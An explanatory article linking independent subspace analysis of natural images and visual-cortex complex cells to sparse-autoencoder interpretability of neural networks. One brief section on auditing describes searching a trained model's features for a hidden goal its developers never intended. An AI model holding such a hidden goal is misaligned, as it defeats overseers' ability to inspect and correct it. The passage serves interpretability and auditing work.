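# What independent subspace analysis of visual cortex teaches machine interpretability

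## What are simple cells, complex cells and learned features?

Independent subspace analysis (ISA) is a statistical method that splits data into groups of components and measures how active each group is as a whole. In *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000) applied it to pictures of natural scenes and obtained units that behave much like complex cells, a type of nerve cell in the primary visual cortex. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained artificial neural network computes from the numbers inside it. Since 2025, they have returned to the idea behind ISA because many features in these networks seem to occupy several dimensions at once. A feature here is a property of the input that a cell, a direction or a group of directions responds to. Both lines of work grew out of the simpler idea that each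 feature has one cell or one direction, which began with recordings from cats.

### Two kinds of cell in the cat's cortex

Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, recorded from single cells in forty anaesthetised cats while projecting spots, slits, edges and bars onto a screen. Each cell has a receptive field, the region of the retina (or of the scene) where light can change the cell's firing. Hubel and Wiesel classed 233 of their 303 cells as simple. A simple cell's field is divided by straight parallel boundaries into parts where light raises the firing and parts where light suppresses it. Effects add up within a part and cancel between parts, so a map of the field usually predicts, at least qualitatively, how the cell will respond to any shape. To excite the cell, a slit of light has to lie at the right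 angle and in the right place.

They called the other 70 cells complex. The responses of these cells depended just as much on orientation. Tilting the stimulus by more than 5 to 10 degrees markedly reduced one cell's response. Position mattered far less, and another cell responded to a vertical edge anywhere along about 16 degrees of the visual field. Spot maps were helpful with simple cells but did not predict how complex cells would respond, and small spots often gave no usable map.

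The counts are uncertain because Hubel and Wiesel studied 117 of the simple cells mainly with moving stimuli, and they thought some of these might have turned out to be complex on closer study. Researchers still dispute whether simple and complex cells are separate classes at all. Hubel and Wiesel also tentatively proposed a wiring scheme in which several simple cells with the same orientation but staggered positions all excite one complex cell. An edge anywhere in the complex cell's larger field then drives at least one of the simple cells, which in turn drives the complex cell. Surprisingly, this makes the complex cell less selective than the simple cells that feed it.

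### One grating, two responses

A grating is a pattern of parallel light and dark stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave. Its phase is the position of the stripes within the receptive field. Suppose a grating has the right orientation and stripe width for both a simple and a complex cell. When a light stripe covers the simple cell's excitatory strip, the cell fires strongly. If the grating shifts by a quarter of a cycle, the strip is half light and half dark, and the effects cancel. If it shifts by another quarter, a dark stripe covers the strip and suppresses the cell. The complex cell fires at about the same rate at every phase.

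The simple cell is close to what engineers call a linear filter. Write the image patch as a list of pixel values x and the receptive field as a list of weights w. The filter's output is the dot product

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

The output is large and positive when light pixels fall on positive weights and dark pixels fall on negative ones. It becomes large and negative when light and dark are swapped. A cell can't fire at a negative rate, so a negative output represents suppression. As the grating moves across the filter, the output varies as A cos φ, where φ is the phase and A depends on the grating's contrast and on how well its orientation and stripe width match the filter.

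Adelson and Bergen (1985), in *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*, showed how to get rid of the oscillation. They wrote about motion, and their filters extend over time as well as space, but the arithmetic is the same for a still image. Next to the original "cosine" filter, place a "sine" filter with the same orientation, stripe width and location, but with its stripes a quarter cycle away. Its output is A sin φ. Square both outputs and add them:

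(A cos φ)² + (A sin φ)² = A².

The phase has dropped out. With A set to 1, the numbers run as follows.

| Phase of the grating | Cosine filter | Sine filter | Sum of squares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 270° | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Adelson and Bergen noted that the steady output of this model, called the energy model, agrees with the behaviour of many complex cells. Later work, such as *Statistical model of natural stimuli predicts edge-like pooling of spatial frequency channels*, used an energy model for responses to still photographs. The model does not fit every complex cell. It gives a light-dark edge and a dark-light edge the same response, but the cell with the 16-degree field fired when one of these edges appeared and when the other disappeared.

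The two outputs in the table can be read as the coordinates of a point in a plane. As the phase changes, the point moves around a circle of radius A. The two filters form a group. The point's distance from the centre is the group norm, which measures how strongly the oriented pattern is present, and its angle is the position within the group, which identifies the version of the pattern. The energy is the square of the group norm. However, the norm combines the grating's contrast with how well its orientation matches the filters, so a faint grating at the perfect orientation and a strong one at a poor orientation can give the same value.

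### Learning the filters from photographs

Adelson and Bergen's filters were a designer's choice. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, obtained filters of a similar kind from photographs alone. They described each image patch I as a weighted sum of basis functions φᵢ, which are small patterns of light and dark, with coefficients aᵢ that change from patch to patch. The sum should rebuild the patch well, and the code should be sparse, meaning that only a few coefficients are far from zero. Both demands go into one cost:

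E = Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ).

The first term of E is the squared error over all pixels. The second penalises activity in the coefficients, where λ sets the weight of sparseness relative to accuracy and σ is a scaling constant. Three choices of S, |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²), gave qualitatively similar results. In training, an inner loop finds the coefficients that minimise E for each patch, and an outer loop then moves the basis functions a little in the direction that lowers E on average over many patches.

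The 192 basis functions began as random noise and were trained on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten pictures of the American northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, most of them had become small, oriented, striped patches that resemble the receptive fields of simple cells. The match is rough (the learned patches were about 1.3 times as long as wide, against about 2 for simple cells), but nobody had built orientation into the functions. Principal component analysis, which looks for perpendicular directions of greatest variance, gives patterns that spread over the whole patch and mostly don't resemble the receptive fields of any known cells.

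Independent component analysis (ICA) arrives at nearly the same place from another starting point. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce it with two people talking in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different mixture of the voices. In matrix form,

x = As,

where s holds the original signals, A the unknown mixing weights and x the recordings. ICA has to recover both A and s from x. It can do so, up to the order, sign and scale of the signals, if the signals are statistically independent, so that the value of one gives no information about the other.

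Two variables can be uncorrelated without being independent. Hyvärinen and Oja give the example of a pair of numbers that takes the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally often. The correlation is zero, but whenever one number is nonzero the other must be zero, so their squares are negatively correlated. When a cosine and a sine filter are applied to natural scenes, their squared outputs tend to be positively correlated, which is called an energy correlation. The outputs themselves can be uncorrelated because phase varies freely, but they still tend to be large in magnitude together because some patches contain a strong edge at the filters' orientation and most do not.

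ICA also needs data that do not follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve). Two independent Gaussian signals of equal variance form a round cloud of points that looks the same after any rotation, so an algorithm cannot find the original axes from the data. When the signals are not Gaussian, their mixtures are usually closer to Gaussian than the signals themselves, so an algorithm can search for the directions along which the data look least Gaussian. Sparse signals are far from Gaussian because their distribution has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, which is why sparse coding and ICA end up with similar filters.

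Before the search, practitioners usually whiten the data with a linear transformation that makes all components uncorrelated and gives them variance one. Only a rotation then remains unknown. For patches of 12 by 12 pixels, this cuts the number of free parameters from 20,736 to 10,296.

Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, ran ICA on 17,595 such patches from four natural scenes. Their comparison with two other methods shows that decorrelation alone does little to determine the filters. Principal component analysis produced global stripes, a symmetrical form of whitening produced tiny centre-and-surround spots, and ICA produced local oriented edges, although all three yield uncorrelated outputs. Edges appeared only when the outputs also had to be as independent as possible. Bell and Sejnowski also warned that a dataset may have no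 truly independent solution; an ICA algorithm still returns filters in that case.

### Why a linear code stops at simple cells

A linear filter cannot become a complex cell, however much data it is trained on. Shifting a grating by half a cycle swaps light and dark, which turns the input x into −x and the filter's output w·x into −w·x. A complex cell's response stays the same under this shift, but a linear filter's output changes sign unless it is zero. Adding linear filters does not help, since the sum is another linear filter.

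Olshausen and Field's coefficients are not strictly linear in the image, because overlapping basis functions can represent the same structure. But their sparseness penalty is the same for a and −a, so reversing the image's contrast reverses the signs of the coefficients. Taking the absolute value doesn't make the response steady as phase changes, because |A cos φ| still falls to zero a quarter cycle from its peak. A steady response requires at least one more filter and a nonlinear step before the outputs are summed. Olshausen and Field left the highly nonlinear cells as an open problem and suggested looking at the statistical dependences that remain in natural images. ISA does this by making the norms of groups of outputs independent, whereas ICA makes single outputs independent.

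### From image patches to activations

A layer of an artificial network also turns each input into a vector, or list of numbers, called its activation. Each number corresponds to a neuron, and a neuron often doesn't stand for just one feature. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Instead of single neurons, they looked for features among directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons.

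Their working hypothesis is superposition, which means that the network represents more features than the layer has dimensions. A plane, for example, can represent three features as arrows of length one from the origin, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with strength 1, the dot product is 1 with its own arrow and −0.5 with each of the others. Setting negative values to zero then recovers the features exactly. If two features are active at strength 1, both read 0.5 instead of 1, and if all three are, the arrows cancel. The scheme therefore depends on features being rarely active. Spaces with many dimensions have room for far more arrows, with far less interference.

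A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover such directions. It is a small network that takes an activation x and computes a strength for each feature,

fᵢ = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)ᵢ,

where Wₑ is a learned matrix, b and bₑ are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. It then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|.

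Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with between 512 and 131,072 features.

If x is an image patch and the dᵢ are basis functions, this is the objective that Olshausen and Field minimised, with activity penalised by its absolute value. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) also used a surplus of directions, studying codes with more elements than the input has effective dimensions. The general problem is now called sparse dictionary learning. The two methods differ mainly in how they compute the strengths. Sparse coding solves a small optimisation problem for every patch, while an SAE computes them in a single pass and allows no negative values. Bricken and colleagues preferred the SAE, although it is the weaker method, partly because it can handle huge data sets and partly because a stronger method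 might recover features that the network itself cannot access.

A standard SAE is limited because it assigns one direction to each feature. If a network stores a property as a circle, the way a cosine and a sine filter together store phase, an SAE will probably split the circle into several features, each covering one arc. These features would be analogous to simple cells. Block-sparse featurizers, which switch whole groups of directions on or off, are an attempt to find the equivalent of complex cells.

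### What an audit has to establish

An audit examines a trained model for undesired knowledge, goals or behaviour, such as a goal its developers never intended. Learned features could help because they let an auditor examine the model's internals as well as its answers. If a feature's strength follows a property across many inputs, that is evidence that the network has learned the property. To find out whether the network is using the property to produce a particular output, the auditor also has to change the feature's strength and see what happens to the output.

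Showing that something is absent is even harder. If a search finds no feature for a hidden goal, the model may not have the goal, or the SAE may have missed it. As of 2023, Bricken and colleagues had looked for a simple measure of whether an SAE was working and found none that satisfied them. They also left open whether networks really consist of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description".

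Vision researchers met these difficulties earlier, and could compare their learned units with recordings from real cells. Three of their questions matter for audits. The first is whether the data or the method caused several directions to be grouped together. The second is whether the rest of the network treats all positions within a group alike, since the group norm can stay steady while the position changes. The third is whether a different algorithm, or the same one started from a different random seed, would have found the same features.

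## How does independent subspace analysis produce an invariant detector?

Adelson and Bergen chose a cosine and a sine filter by hand and added their squared outputs. ISA also adds the squared outputs of several filters in a group, but it learns the filters from data. Hyvärinen and Hoyer developed the method by combining Kohonen's representation of a variable feature as a subspace with Cardoso's extension of ICA to components with more than one dimension.

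### Features with several dimensions

In *Emergence of invariant-feature detectors in the adaptive-subspace self-organizing map*, Kohonen (1996) represents a feature that can take many forms as a linear subspace, which is the set of all weighted sums of a few patterns. *Natural Image Statistics*, a textbook by Hyvärinen, Hurri and Hoyer (2009), explains why this is useful with a set of templates that show one shape at many positions. If the shape in the image is at one of those positions, giving that template a weight of one and the others zero reproduces it. If the shape is between two positions, the average of the two neighbouring templates is often good enough. The subspace therefore covers positions that no single template shows.

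To turn the subspace into a detector, take filters w₁, …, wₘ that are perpendicular to one another and have length one. The combination of them that comes closest to an image patch x uses the ordinary filter outputs sᵢ = wᵢ·x as weights, and its squared error is

‖x‖² − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₘ²).

The sum in brackets is the squared group norm. Write r for the norm itself:

r = √(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₘ²).

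For a patch of given contrast, a large r means that some member of the feature's family matches the patch well, whichever member it is. With two filters a quarter cycle apart, r² is the output of the energy model.

Kohonen learned such subspaces with a self-organizing map, a network whose units compete to represent each input. He trained it on patterns that moved or that he displaced at random, and the units became translation-invariant filters, although he had not specified a formula for their shape. Rotating or zooming the pictures during training produced other kinds of filter. A follow-up by Kohonen et al., *Self-Organized Formation of Various Invariant-Feature Filters in the Adaptive-Subspace SOM*, found that when the inputs contained several kinds of transformation, different units became tuned to different transformations.

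ICA cannot recover a signal's sign or scale, so the data determine only the line on which each component lies. *Multidimensional independent component analysis* (Cardoso, 1998) showed that the ICA model has a unique solution when stated in terms of these lines, which are one-dimensional subspaces. Cardoso then extended the model to planes and larger subspaces, so that a component becomes a short list of numbers that may depend on one another but not on the numbers in any other component. In his example, an electrocardiogram of a pregnant woman, the mother's heartbeat took up two dimensions and the foetus's took up one.

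Cardoso's general definition does not specify how the numbers inside a component are distributed, so it gives no single value for the component's strength. Kohonen's subspaces have such a value but no probability model of images. Hyvärinen and Hoyer combined the two by assuming that the probability of a group's outputs depends only on the group norm.

### Two filters with A = 3

Suppose a group contains a cosine filter and a sine filter, and a grating of the right orientation and stripe width drives them with amplitude 3. Their outputs are s₁ = 3 cos φ and s₂ = 3 sin φ.

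| Phase φ | Cosine filter s₁ | Sine filter s₂ | Group norm r | Sum of absolute outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 45° | 2.12 | 2.12 | 3 | 4.24 |
| 90° | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The norm r stays at 3, and the angle θ, which gives the position within the group, equals the phase. The outputs can be recovered exactly from r and θ, since s₁ = r cos θ and s₂ = r sin θ. An invariant detector keeps r and discards θ.

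The last column matters for learning because a common form of ICA penalises the absolute values of the outputs. This penalty is larger for the grating at 45 degrees than for the same grating at 0 degrees, as if the image were more complicated, whereas a penalty on r is the same for both.

### A likelihood built on group norms

ISA describes each patch as a weighted sum of patterns, just as ICA does, with as many patterns as the data have dimensions. The weights can then be computed exactly by applying the filters. What changes is the assumed probability of the weights. A conference paper by Hyvärinen and Hoyer, *Emergence of Topography and Complex Cell Properties from Natural Images*, gives the density for one group as

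log p = −α·r + β,

where α is a positive constant and β makes the total probability equal to one. Large norms are less probable than small ones, and all outputs with the same norm are equally probable. The density is a version of the exponential distribution for several dimensions. Hyvärinen and Hoyer chose a sparse density because projections of natural images onto practically any subspace have norms with a sparse distribution.

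Groups are independent of one another, so their log probabilities add up. For T patches x₁, …, x_T, with r_k(x_t) the norm of group k on patch t, the log-likelihood is

log L = Σₜ Σₖ [−α·r_k(x_t) + β] + T log |det W|.

W is the matrix whose rows are the filters. The determinant corrects for any stretching by the filters. After whitening, only a rotation is left to find, and since rotations do not stretch anything, the last term is zero. The β terms are constant too. Maximising the likelihood therefore means finding the rotation that minimises the sum of the group norms.

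The sum of the group norms can't shrink to zero, because a rotation preserves length. On every patch, the squared norms of all the groups add up to ‖x‖². If ‖x‖² is 9 and one group holds all of it, the norms add up to 3. If two groups share it equally, each has a norm of 2.12 and the total is 4.24. The likelihood is highest when, on most patches, a few groups hold nearly all the energy. How a group's energy is divided among its own filters doesn't affect the likelihood.

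Maximizing the likelihood can put filters of different phase into the same group, as a small example shows. Suppose there are four filters, a cosine and a sine for vertical gratings and a cosine and a sine for horizontal ones. Each patch contains one grating of amplitude 3, either vertical or horizontal, at a random phase. If the filters are grouped by orientation, the norms of the two groups' outputs are 3 and 0 on every patch. Their total is 3, the smallest possible when ‖x‖ is 3. If instead one group holds both cosine filters and the other both sine filters, the total is 3|cos φ| + 3|sin φ|, which averages about 3.82 over all phases. Grouping by orientation gives the smaller total and therefore the higher likelihood.

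Other data would reverse the choice. Suppose every patch contained a vertical and a horizontal grating together, both at phase 0. Grouping by orientation would then give a penalty of 3 + 3 = 6, while grouping the two cosine filters would give √18, or about 4.24. The resulting detector would pool across orientation, so the density alone doesn't determine which property a detector will ignore. In the original case, the vertical cosine and sine filters belong in one group because phase varies freely while their energies rise and fall together.

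Hyvärinen and colleagues reach the same conclusion through the central limit theorem, by which sums of independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. Adding the energies of independent filters gives a total less sparse than the separate energies, while adding perfectly dependent energies does not reduce sparseness. Searching for groups with sparse norms therefore amounts to searching for filters whose energies are strongly correlated.

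In the two-dimensional version of the density, α is √3 if each output has variance one. The two outputs are uncorrelated but still dependent, because their squares have a covariance of 2/3. When one output is far from zero, the other spreads more widely around zero, so a plot of the conditional distribution looks like a bow tie.

One way to generate such outputs is to draw two independent Gaussian numbers for each patch and multiply both by a shared random strength d. Any distribution for d gives a density that depends only on the norm. In an image, d could be how strongly one orientation is present near one place. The contrast of the whole patch is a separate factor that scales all filter outputs together. Hyvärinen and colleagues therefore first reduce differences in overall contrast, which makes the finer dependencies easier to see, and then fit ISA with a separate d for each group.

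The same symmetry makes the choice of filters inside a group arbitrary, because rotating them within their subspace changes neither the norm nor the likelihood.

### The learning rule

Hyvärinen and Hoyer search for the best filters by gradient ascent, changing each filter a little in the direction that raises the likelihood. For filter i in group k and a single patch x, the rule is

Δwᵢ ∝ x · sᵢ · g(r_k), with g(r_k) = −α/r_k.

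This follows from differentiating −α·r_k with respect to wᵢ. A Hebbian rule would change the filter by the product of the input x and the filter's output sᵢ. Hebbian learning strengthens a connection when the cells at both ends are active together. The factor g depends on the output of the whole group and is the same for all its filters. Hyvärinen and Hoyer therefore interpret the rule as Hebbian learning modulated by the complex cell that the filters feed. A real cortex would need some signal from the complex cell back to the simple cells to implement this rule.

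The minus sign in g looks wrong for a Hebbian rule, because each step weakens the filter's response to the patch. But the algorithm also keeps all filters at length one and perpendicular to one another, and this cancels any uniform shrinking. On whitened data the average of x·sᵢ is simply wᵢ. Adding a positive constant c to the modulation therefore alters the length of the filters, which the algorithm resets anyway, and leaves the solution unchanged. The rule can be rewritten as

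Δwᵢ ∝ x · sᵢ · (c − α/r_k).

The bracket is positive when the group is strongly active and negative when it is weakly active. On balance, filters strengthen their responses to patches that excite the whole group and weaken their responses to patches that hardly excite it.

If the earlier grating with amplitude 3 has a phase of 80 degrees, the cosine filter's output is only 0.52, while the sine filter's is 2.95. With α and c both equal to 1, the bracket in ISA is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67, so the cosine filter strengthens its small response. In ICA the filter is alone in its group, so r is 0.52 and the bracket is 1 − 1/0.52, about −0.92, which would weaken the filter's response to the same patch. Sharing the modulation lets a filter learn from a grating even when the other filter in its group responds much more strongly.

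Nothing in the rule refers to the patch before or after. It gives the same average step if someone shuffles the patches.

### Results on photographs

Hyvärinen and Hoyer cut 50,000 patches of 16 by 16 pixels at random from black-and-white photographs of animals, meadows and forests. They subtracted each patch's mean brightness, kept the 160 principal components with the most variance and whitened them. The main run had 160 filters in 40 groups of four.

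Discarding the remaining components removes mainly the finest detail. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that this is necessary when studying phase, because at the highest frequency a pixel grid can show, the stripes are one pixel wide and their phase is no longer properly defined.

The learned filters were small, oriented and striped, like those from ICA. Filters within a group had nearly the same orientation and frequency and lay close together, but their phases differed considerably. The groups behaved much as complex cells do. As phase varied, a group's weakest response was usually at least two thirds of its strongest. Its response was also stable under small shifts in position, but not under changes in orientation.

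The two-thirds figure is some way from perfect invariance. For a group of two equally strong filters whose phases differ by δ, up to a quarter cycle, the ratio of the weakest to the strongest norm is tan(δ/2). This ratio is 1 at the ideal spacing of 90 degrees and two thirds at about 67 degrees, so a pair can be more than 20 degrees off the ideal and still meet the two-thirds standard.

Hyvärinen and Hoyer fixed the group size and the squaring in advance, but they also tried groups of two and eight. Groups of four filters tolerated shifts much better than groups of two. Two filters at the same location are enough to cancel the effect of phase for a grating that fills the receptive field. A small patch of stripes can also move out of the field, and additional filters at slightly different locations help the group keep responding to it. Phase and position are hard to separate here because changing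 a grating's phase is the same as moving it slightly at right angles to its stripes, though moving a short edge along its own length is a different change.

In a later run, Hyvärinen and colleagues used 50,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, reduced to 256 dimensions, and divided the filters into 64 groups of four. The gratings preferred by filters in the same group had strongly correlated orientations but unrelated phases. The ten groups with the sparsest norms had narrow tuning curves for orientation and frequency. Some of their phase tuning curves were almost flat, while others still had clear peaks. Most groups preferred high frequencies.

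A footnote in their account changes what should impress the reader about these curves. Squaring and adding the outputs of filters with random weights gives similarly flat phase curves. If filter i responds to a moving grating with amplitude aᵢ and preferred phase δᵢ, the sum of squares is

½ Σᵢ aᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ aᵢ² cos(2φ − 2δᵢ).

Only the second part depends on φ, and it mostly cancels when the preferred phases are spread out. Phase tolerance is therefore easy to get, but a group of random filters is not selective for one orientation and one frequency. ISA learned the combination of phase tolerance and selectivity from the photographs.

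ISA could also have learned groups that tolerate changes in orientation, like the steerable filters used in computer vision. One such group pairs a detector for vertical edges with one for horizontal edges, both made from the slopes of a round, bell-shaped blob. Weighting the two by cos α and sin α and adding them gives the same edge detector turned to any angle α, so the group norm can detect an edge of any orientation. But nearly all the groups ISA found varied in phase. Hyvärinen and colleagues conclude that tolerance to phase gives a better statistical model of natural images than tolerance to orientation.

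The groups also partly account for the dependencies they were designed to model. Squared outputs correlated much more strongly within groups than between them. The model requires the correlations between groups to be zero, but many were nonzero in the photographs.

ICA is the special case of ISA with one filter per group, so the two models can be compared by likelihood. On patches of 24 by 24 pixels, Hyvärinen and colleagues found that the likelihood rose as the groups grew from one filter and peaked at 32 filters per group. They warned against taking the peak seriously, because it depended a lot on how they had corrected for contrast. The results are less favourable for redundancy reduction, the degree to which a code removes information that its outputs share. *What is the Goal of Complex Cell Coding in V1?* cites a 2010 comparison by Sinz, Simoncelli and Bethge in which subspace ICA gained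 very little on this measure. Both results can hold, since a likelihood can rise consistently by a small amount. But the small gain weakens the case that the cortex has complex cells *because* they make its code less redundant. It doesn't affect the separate finding that ISA can learn such detectors.

### Still images and image sequences

Before ISA, the usual explanation of how a cell could learn invariance relied on time. When an object moves, successive images show it in different positions, so a cell that learns to keep responding will learn to ignore position. In *Learning Invariance from Transformation Sequences* (Földiák, 1991), a network learned to tolerate shifts by training on sequences of shifting patterns. Its learning rule was local, meaning that it used only signals available at each connection. Földiák suggested that complex cells might develop in this way. According to Hyvärinen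 and Hoyer, Kohonen's map also depended on order, because it learned shift invariance only when consecutive patches came from nearby places in the image.

Hyvärinen and Hoyer drew every patch from an independent random location, so no patch was a shifted version of the one before. The groups still became tolerant to phase and small shifts. They took this as proof that static images contain enough information to explain the properties of complex cells. That information is in the energy correlations, which appear across unrelated photographs.

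This shows that these properties can be learned without temporal order, but not that the cortex learns them that way. The properties can also be learned from image sequences. In *Slow feature analysis yields a rich repertoire of complex cell properties*, Berkes and Wiskott (2005) trained functions to vary as slowly as possible over such sequences and reported a good qualitative and quantitative match with complex cells in the primary visual cortex.

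If sparseness and slowness produced the same filters, nobody could infer from the filters which goal the brain uses. Lies, Häfner and Bethge (2014) compared the two in *Slowness and Sparseness Have Diverging Effects on Complex Cell Learning*. They kept the architecture of ISA, with two filters per group and a sum of squares, but replaced the goal of sparse norms with the goal of norms that change slowly from one frame to the next. They trained both versions on patches of 121 pixels and inspected the complete set of filters from each.

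On sequences of shifting patches, slowness produced sine waves that covered the whole patch. The two filters in a group had almost the same orientation and frequency and were about a quarter cycle apart, so the pair tolerated changes in phase but had no particular location. Slowness gave similar results on natural films. Sparseness produced small, localized filters. Lies and colleagues reason that the slowest cells have large receptive fields because any cell has to stop responding when a moving object leaves its field. A sparse cell responds rarely, which it can do by responding only to one small place.

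They argue that earlier researchers missed the difference partly because those researchers looked only at low-frequency filters. At low frequencies, one or two cycles fill a small patch, so a global filter and a localized one look much the same. Real complex cells rarely have the many repeated stripes that slowness predicts at higher frequencies. On this measure, sparse coding of still images fits the cortex better than slowness alone.

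Slowness may still contribute. Lies and colleagues also trained filters on weighted mixtures of slowness and sparseness, and found a mixture that achieved more than 80 per cent of the possible gain on each. Its filters looked much like those of ISA, so a cortex that used both principles could have receptive fields that are hard to distinguish from those of a cortex that used sparseness alone. To tell the two apart, Lies and colleagues proposed comparing the receptive fields that develop when images move smoothly with those that develop when images jump.

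## What does topographic ICA add to fixed groups?

ISA sorts its filters into separate groups and assumes that the groups are independent, but in photographs the squared outputs of filters in different groups remain correlated. *Topographic Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki, 2001) lets the groups overlap. The method places all the filters on a grid where nearby filters may be active together, and their dependence fades with distance instead of stopping at the edge of a group.

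### What ICA leaves behind

ICA looks for independent components, but the components it finds in real data often depend on one another. Hyvärinen and colleagues treated this remaining dependence as information about how the components are related. They made it part of the search instead of measuring it after an ordinary run of ICA, because images have more possible components than one run can return. The selection varies with the starting point, so a run may miss the component most closely related to one it finds.

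Most ICA methods force the outputs to be uncorrelated, which leaves energy correlation as the simplest dependence to model. To construct it, take two independent variables z₁ and z₂ with mean zero and variance one, and multiply both by the same random scale σ:

s₁ = σz₁ and s₂ = σz₂.

Writing E for an average, the covariance of s₁ and s₂ is E[σ²]·E[z₁]·E[z₂], which is zero. The covariance of their squares is

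E[σ⁴] − (E[σ²])² = var(σ²),

which is positive whenever the size of the scale varies.

Suppose that s₁ = σz₁ and s₂ = σz₂, where z₁ and z₂ are each +1 or −1 with equal probability and σ is 1 or 3 with equal probability. The product s₁s₂ is then 1, −1, 9 or −9 equally often, so it averages zero. The squares are either both 1 or both 9. Each square averages 5, and their product averages (1 + 81)/2 = 41, so their covariance is 41 − 25 = 16, which is also the variance of σ². If s₁ is 3, s₂ is 3 or −3 with equal probability. With Gaussian z's, s₁ and s₂ no longer have exactly the same size, but the covariance of their squares is still 16.

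### Overlapping groups on a grid

Where ISA gives a whole group one shared scale, topographic ICA gives each component i its own scale σᵢ, which depends on hidden variables u₁, …, uₙ, one for each position on the grid:

σᵢ = φ(Σₖ h(i,k)·uₖ), and sᵢ = σᵢzᵢ.

The researcher fixes the neighbourhood function h(i,k) in advance to specify which positions count as close to i. On a line, h might be 1 for positions at most one step apart and 0 for all others. The hidden variables u are independent of one another and never negative, and the function φ only rises or only falls. To generate an image patch, the model draws the u's, sums them within each neighbourhood, uses φ to turn each sum into a scale, multiplies each scale by its own random zᵢ, and mixes the results into pixels as in ordinary ICA.

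Components that lie close together share hidden variables. On the line, component 5 depends on u₄, u₅ and u₆, and component 6 depends on u₅, u₆ and u₇, so they share two. Components 5 and 7 share only u₆, and components 5 and 8 share none and are fully independent. If every u has variance v, the covariances of the sums inside φ are 2v, v and 0 for these three pairs.

The exact likelihood of this model involves an integral over all possible values of the u's, which nobody can solve in closed form. Hyvärinen and colleagues assumed Gaussian z's and set φ(y) = 1/√y, so that a component is active when the u's around it are small. They then replaced a square root of the summed u's in the integral with the square root of the component's own term, which can only be smaller. The result is a lower bound on the likelihood:

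log L̃ = Σₜ Σⱼ G(eⱼ(xₜ)) + T log |det W|, with eⱼ(x) = Σᵢ h(i,j)(wᵢ·x)².

The local energy eⱼ is the sum of squared filter outputs in the neighbourhood of position j. G can be the function ISA uses, −α√e + β. Fitting the model to whitened data then means finding the rotation that minimises the sum of the neighbourhood norms.

ICA and ISA are both special cases of topographic ICA. If each component's neighbourhood contains only that component, the formula becomes that of ICA. If h(i,j) is 1 for components in the same group and 0 otherwise, the local energies are squared group norms and the formula becomes that of ISA, except that it counts each group once for every member. When the groups are equal in size, this doesn't change which filters are best.

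A small example shows why overlapping neighbourhoods put filters in order. Six filters form a ring, and each neighbourhood consists of a filter and the two beside it. On one patch, two filters have outputs of 2.12 and the rest output zero. If the two active filters are adjacent, the six neighbourhood norms add up to 10.24. If one filter separates them, the total is 11.49, and if they are on opposite sides of the ring, it is 12.73. The total is smallest when filters that are often active together are side by side.

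The order in topographic ICA comes entirely from which filters are active together. It can't come from the distance between weight vectors, which defines similarity in Kohonen's self-organizing map, because the filters are perpendicular after whitening and therefore all equally far apart.

To check the approximation, Hyvärinen and colleagues generated artificial data from the model, with 20 components on a ring. The algorithm recovered both the components and their order from several random starting points. When they gave it a neighbourhood smaller than the true one, it recovered the order only in patches. A neighbourhood slightly larger than the true one helped, which somewhat surprised them. The true size is unknown for real data.

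### Photographs and brain signals

The main experiment used the same kind of photographs, small patches and preparation as the ISA study. The grid was a torus, meaning its opposite edges were joined, so no filter lay at a border. Each neighbourhood was a 3 by 3 square of filters.

Topographic ICA learned filters that looked like those of ordinary ICA, but arranged them so that neighbours tended to have similar orientations, frequencies and locations, while their phases differed widely. Summing the squared outputs in a neighbourhood therefore gives something close to the energy model of a complex cell, and each filter is at the centre of its own neighbourhood. The phases differ partly because the algorithm requires all filters to be perpendicular, and two filters with the same orientation, frequency, location and phase would be identical.

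The map also depended on the size of the neighbourhood. With 5 by 5 squares, orientation and location determined the order of the filters, frequency had little influence, and the filters became longer. With a cross of five filters, the order was so weak that the results resembled ordinary ICA. With 3 by 3 neighbourhoods, energy correlations fell with distance, as the model predicts, but levelled off above zero at distances where the model predicts no correlation.

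Hyvärinen and colleagues tested whether the neighbourhoods behaved like complex cells by changing one property of a striped stimulus at a time. The small patches gave unsatisfactory results, probably because they had too few filters for position to change smoothly across the map. A larger run with 625 filters and 5 by 5 neighbourhoods worked better. As phase varied, a neighbourhood's weakest response was usually at least half of its strongest, compared with two thirds for most ISA groups. The neighbourhoods tolerated shifts better than single filters did and were about as selective for orientation.

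Topographic ICA can also be used outside vision. Magnetoencephalography measures the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces around the head, but muscles and nearby devices contaminate the recordings. Hyvärinen and colleagues recorded two minutes of data on 122 channels while a volunteer blinked, moved their eyes from side to side and clenched their teeth for 20 seconds. They reduced the data to 20 dimensions and fitted topographic ICA with the components arranged in a ring. It separated much the same signals as ordinary ICA, but placed seven signals from the clenching next to one another, ordered by which side of the head they came from. The signals from blinks and sideways eye movements were also adjacent.

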